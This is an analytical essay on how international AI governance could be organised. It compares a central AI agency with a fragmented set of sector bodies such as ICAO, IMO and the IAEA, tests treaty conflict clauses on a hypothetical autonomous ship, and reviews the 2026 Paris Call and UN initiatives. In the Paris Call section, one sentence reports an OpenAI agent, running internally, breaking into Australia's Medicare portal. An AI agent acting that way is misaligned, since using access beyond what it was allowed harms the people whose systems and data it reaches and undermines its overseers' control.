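Sector bodies could add an AI field to their reporting forms without creating a new institution. Some governments and researchers want much more, up to a single international body for AI. Others think a regime complex, in which several bodies share a subject with no agreed ranking, would oversee AI better, or is at least the most governments will accept. Where the risk is catastrophic, the better arrangement is the one that leaves fewer dangerous uses of AI without adequate rules.

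Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, look for lessons in how states have organised trade, environmental protection and other subjects. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental protection is split among hundreds of treaties with no body in charge.

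### Authority, cost and speed

A central body can have great influence over other institutions. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with WTO rules. An AI agency with similar influence could push ICAO and IMO to write stricter software rules. It could also discourage them from writing any, if they feared contradicting it.

Without a central authority, contradictions between treaties can last for decades. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, which industrialised countries later agreed to limit under the Kyoto Protocol. Governments did not agree to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol until 2016.

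A single body would also be cheaper to attend. A small state that wants a say on AI in transport and energy must now send experts to ICAO in Montréal, IMO in London and the IAEA in Vienna, and each body has to find its own machine-learning specialists. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before joined any discussion on AI.

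The main drawback of centralising is that it is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, begun in 1986, took 91 months for 125 parties to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected agreement on AI to be harder than on most subjects, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

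A central body can also be fragile. Companies that want weaker rules have only one institution to lobby, and if it fails, governments may be reluctant to try again. A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept most of its targets non-binding so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The United States later left.

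Forum shopping can help or harm. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners for a ban on landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and got their treaty in 1997. Similarly, ICAO moved faster once airlines faced the EU's rival carbon charge. A single AI body would stop state C, the flag State in the ship example, from favouring IMO over a stricter forum. It would also leave A and B with no other forum if the body did nothing.

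Centralising AI rules can make gaps less likely but wider. Suppose five industries use dangerous AI, and each has its own body with an 80% chance of writing adequate rules, independently of the others. On average, one industry will lack adequate rules, and the chance that all five will have them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a single central body that has the same 80% chance of success, the average number of uncovered industries is still one, but there is an 80% chance that all five are covered and a 20% chance that none are.

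If every uncovered industry adds the same small risk of a catastrophe, the total risk depends on the average number of uncovered industries. That average is the same for one central body as for many sector bodies if each is equally likely to succeed. A central body therefore reduces the risk only if it is more likely to succeed than a typical sector body, or if it catches dangers that no sector body would see. The first is doubtful because large negotiations are slow. The second is more plausible, because separate bodies miss dangers such as a faulty AI model used in aircraft maintenance, shipping and power plants.

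### Defenders of many bodies

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments were unlikely to create one comprehensive institution. They expected a loose set of bodies with different functions, such as assessing the science, setting standards and spreading the benefits of AI. On this view, ICAO and IMO would keep their roles, and the task would be to coordinate the various bodies.

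Huw Roberts and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Global AI Governance* (2024). They considered the existing set of institutions weak, and blamed competition between states, the poor condition of international organisations and disagreement over priorities. Because those problems would also hinder a new agency, they recommended giving existing institutions more capacity and coordinating them better.

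The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more enthusiastic about fragmentation. It argues that rules increasingly take shape where organisations use AI, such as in credit decisions and drug laboratories, and that companies able to navigate different national rules will shape the technology's future. That may be good advice for a bank, but it is much less reassuring for a coastal state whose waters a foreign ship crosses, because the state did not choose the ship's software and cannot negotiate with its supplier.

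Critics of fragmentation worry most about arbitrage, in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds that a company could base itself in a permissive country and reach stricter markets through intermediaries. It also notes that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while smaller ones may have to stay out of some markets.

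Marwala does not conclude that the world needs one regulator, and thinks national sovereignty makes one unlikely. Marwala's proposed remedy is for countries to recognise one another's certificates if they rest on strong common standards, and for developers to keep auditable records of how they train and test each model.

Aviation shows why governments need to agree on common tests for AI before they recognise each other's AI certificates. ICAO has no specific minimum standard for machine-learning software, so when countries recognise each other's aircraft certificates, they accept whatever the most lenient regulator approves. Recognising AI certificates without common tests would make it easier for companies to seek approval from a lenient regulator.

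### Evidence from other regimes

Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) that banks moved money to countries with lighter rules. The effect was significantly stronger where the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well, so lax rules alone did not attract much money. AI developers likewise need power, chips and skilled staff, which limits where they can move. Shipowners are less constrained because they can change a ship's registry without moving its business.

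The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for only some countries. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), estimated that those countries cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that their carbon footprints, which include emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. An AI treaty without the main ship registries could have a similar result, making ships under the parties' flags safer while leaving the software unchanged on ships under other flags that serve their ports.

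Overlap can also lead to a useful division of labour. Tyler Pratt's *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018) examined more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations working on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. It found that organisations that deferred to each other, by accepting another's rules or authority, were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of the problem. IMO defers in this way when it makes the IAEA's packaging rules for radioactive cargo compulsory. The study measured what organisations wrote, but not whether states obeyed.

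Whether organisations cooperate seems to depend on their most powerful members. Richard Clark found in *Pool or Duel?* (2021) that international lenders were more likely to pool resources when their leading members were geopolitically aligned. ICAO and IMO have largely the same members, which should make cooperation between them fairly easy. Cooperation would be harder for an AI treaty led by Europe and rejected by Washington and Beijing.

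In health, several organisations achieved more but also hindered one another. Regien Biesma and colleagues (2009) reviewed 31 studies and reports on three large programmes that financed the fight against HIV in poorer countries, based on fieldwork from 2002 to 2007. The review found that the programmes had expanded treatment and services quickly, but had also distorted national policies and distracted governments from strengthening their wider health systems. A maritime authority with five inspectors could face the same problem if an AI treaty, the IMO and a trade partner each required a separate report on the same software.

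The best evidence that overlap strengthens compliance comes from shipping, where port states check ships that the flag state has already certified. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) analysed inspections by Swedish officials between 1996 and 2001 and found that inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of the fall may reflect ships being inspected when their condition was unusually poor, but a second authority with its own power to detain ships does seem to improve compliance.

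These results apply only in part to catastrophic AI risk. Researchers can study compliance with loan terms or fire-safety rules because they have thousands of cases, but a disaster caused by a shared AI model might happen only once. Governments also don't assign subjects to one body or several at random, so the difference in results may come from the subjects rather than the number of bodies. The studies do support preferring overlap in which the second body can check the first, as port inspectors do, over overlap in which each body asks for the same information.

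Cihon and colleagues proposed tracking the AI regime complex by measuring how far its rules contradict each other, whether its institutions take steps to cooperate, and whether those institutions fill gaps without prompting. They suggested surveying officials, mapping which bodies cite each other, and using software to compare texts. For aviation, shipping and nuclear power, the gaps would deserve the most attention, because voluntary codes rarely contradict other rules.

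### Four designs and their place for sector bodies

**A framework convention.** States would agree on general duties in one treaty and add detailed protocols later. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain that such a treaty normally sets shared objectives and broad commitments and creates a standing conference of its parties to negotiate the protocols. The Council of Europe's AI convention is called a framework convention, but Villalobos and Maas want a separate treaty open to all states. They think the Council's treaty largely repeats existing law, and states that did not negotiate it can join only if all its parties agree. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), which summarizes a study of the negotiations, also concludes that exemptions for companies and national security will probably weaken the Council's treaty.

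Protocols can take a long time to follow a convention. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol, however, entered into force only four months after the ozone convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid treaty that would immediately set specific duties where states already agree, list the protocols they must negotiate, and perhaps set deadlines. They would also tie market access to compliance.

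Their proposal could accommodate sector bodies well. The main convention could require states to test general-purpose models and share incident reports, while a shipping protocol left steering software to IMO. But usually only parties to the main convention can join its protocols. Under that rule, C could not join the shipping protocol without joining the convention, even though it belonged to IMO. It might therefore be better for IMO to adopt the shipping rules itself and for the convention to refer to them.

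In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO and IMO. It would certify countries, based on the quality of their oversight, rather than individual companies or AI systems. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

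Aviation shows how such certificates can gain force. ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States makes its own assessments against ICAO's standards. If a country fails the American assessment, its airlines cannot add new routes to the United States. Finance offers a closer test, where Julia Morse (2019) found that countries publicly listed for weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing were more likely to pass the recommended laws, because banks and investors treated the list as a warning.

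In the ship example, the organisation would examine whether C supervises AI properly and whether D, where the developers work, does too. A failing grade for D would affect every ship that uses its software, which the MASS Code cannot achieve. But members would also need a rule on port entry, because a ship calling at a port is not an import. They would have to justify their import bans under WTO law and avoid duplicating IMO's audits of maritime authorities.

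In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and restrict their use. Guterres spoke favourably of a similar agency that year. The IAEA is a less encouraging model than these proposals imply, because its safety standards are largely advisory and its strongest powers, which concern nuclear material, took time to develop. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, it began work in 1957, and the treaty that requires most states to accept its full inspections entered into force in 1970.

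Inspectors could perhaps count AI chips as they count uranium, but a company can easily copy a model once it is trained. A central AI agency would therefore do better at supervising training than at tracking a model's later uses. It could test a widely used model once and pass the results to ICAO, IMO and the IAEA, none of which deals with the supplier. That would be a good division of labour, provided the agency tested ordinary reliability as well as dangerous capabilities. Tests of dangerous capabilities alone would miss faults such as dropping rows from maintenance tables.

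*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that obey their users except where an instruction would break a designated treaty. States could then make more credible promises about how their agents will behave, with less need for intrusive inspections. The proposal covers only agents that states use, so it could apply to an agent that a state uses to assign berths in its port, but it would not apply to a shipping company's steering software.

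Suppose C's unaudited ship requests a berth from the agent. If A has designated only the AI treaty, the agent turns the ship away and A breaks its promise to C. If A has designated only the shipping treaty, the agent lets the ship in and A breaks its promise to B. If A has designated both, the agent has no lawful option. Choosing which treaties to load into the agent therefore has the same effect as a conflict clause, and A's programmers would make that choice unless the negotiators had already written such a clause.

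### Three conflict clauses tested on the ship

Assume again that A and B have joined an AI treaty requiring software audits, C has not, and an older treaty obliges all three to admit certified ships. The negotiators of the AI treaty could choose among these clauses, or combine them:

- **Sector first:** "If another treaty regulates the safety of a product, that treaty prevails over this one."
- **AI treaty first:** "If this treaty conflicts with another, the parties must follow this one."
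- **Equivalence:** "A party must accept a sector body's certificate in place of an audit if that body checks AI at least as strictly. If not, the party must require the audit, unless it owes entry to a state outside this treaty."

| Clause | Unaudited ship under B's flag | Unaudited ship under C's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Sector first | A must admit it | A must admit it |
| AI treaty first | A must refuse it | A owes C entry and owes B a refusal |
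| Equivalence, while IMO has no comparable check | A must refuse it | A must admit it |
| Equivalence, once IMO has a comparable check | A must admit it if it passed IMO's check | A must admit it if it passed IMO's check |

The sector-first clause never puts A in breach, but A and B gain nothing from it, because ships still enter port without audits. Its worst fault is that it yields to a shipping treaty that regulates safety in general and has no rule on AI. Negotiators could fix this by making the clause yield only to treaties that regulate the AI itself.

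Even with a clause that puts the AI treaty first, A faces the same strict conflict, because the clause cannot take away C's rights. The clause would work if nearly every state joined the treaty, and near-universal membership is a large part of why the similar rule in the UN Charter works. But states with large ship registries, whose absence matters most, have the least reason to join.

The equivalence clause lets A always keep both of its promises. It also gives IMO a reason to act, because shipowners would rather pass one check than two. The agreement on high-seas biodiversity already does something similar when it excuses states from a second environmental assessment. However, C's ships dock without audits until IMO adopts a comparable check.

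Someone must also decide what counts as comparable. If A and B each decided alone, they could disagree about the same certificate, much as flag States can disagree about when SOLAS is "impracticable or insufficient" for an autonomous ship. A joint committee of the treaty's parties and IMO would be better placed to judge. I would choose this clause, with such a committee and a requirement that the parties review the exception for outsiders if IMO has not acted by a set date.

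The conflict over C's ship is mostly hypothetical while the MASS Code remains voluntary. It would become real if the binding code, planned for 2032, did not require audits. An AI treaty concluded in the next few years would be older than the binding code, so the rule that the later treaty prevails would favour the code among states that belonged to both. Any clause should therefore cover future treaties as well as existing ones, and IMO should put a matching clause in the code.

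### The Paris Call and the UN

Governments have so far preferred declarations. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI safety and security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave an initial count of six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica.

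The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. None of the largest ship registries, such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, is on the Dutch list.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents. The text mentions earlier AI summits and the UN Security Council but not ICAO, IMO or the IAEA. Its promises are also soft. On reporting, signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information on time and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

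Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control "during training and internal use", which probably goes further than the EU's AI Act. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running internally, so this promise would have covered it. But being able to shut it down would not have helped until somebody noticed the breach.

Macron has proposed making acceptance of the Call's principles a condition of market access. Judging by the EU's carbon charge, this could succeed with smaller economies but fail with the United States and China. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a foreign AI model in an emergency. Cutting off a model used by a ship's remote control centre or a power grid could cause an accident unless a safe fallback took over, as the MASS Code requires when a ship loses its connection.

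The UN has built two institutions that all states can use, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It presented a preliminary report at the dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July. The panel gives governments shared evidence and the dialogue gives them a place to talk, but neither can make rules for ICAO, IMO or any other body.

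An AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called on governments to begin discussing a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. At the summit on 23 November 2026, Guterres went further and urged governments to finish the framework within a year and back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

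The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In both industries, national regulators provided most of that oversight, since ICAO does not certify airliners and the IAEA does not license power plants. The comparison therefore supports requiring every state to have a competent regulator at least as much as it supports creating a global inspectorate.

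A year is very little time to negotiate a broad treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years to negotiate among fairly like-minded governments, and it is still not in force. Governments adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but it covered one narrow duty, and the disaster had caused widespread fear.

A treaty that only required states to report serious AI incidents and near misses to each other and to the relevant sector body might be possible in that time. Guterres called in Bridgetown for more transparency about both. Such a treaty would do more about shared faults than most of the larger proposals, and it would require much less of Washington and Beijing than a central regulator would. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next secretary-general will have to persuade the two governments.
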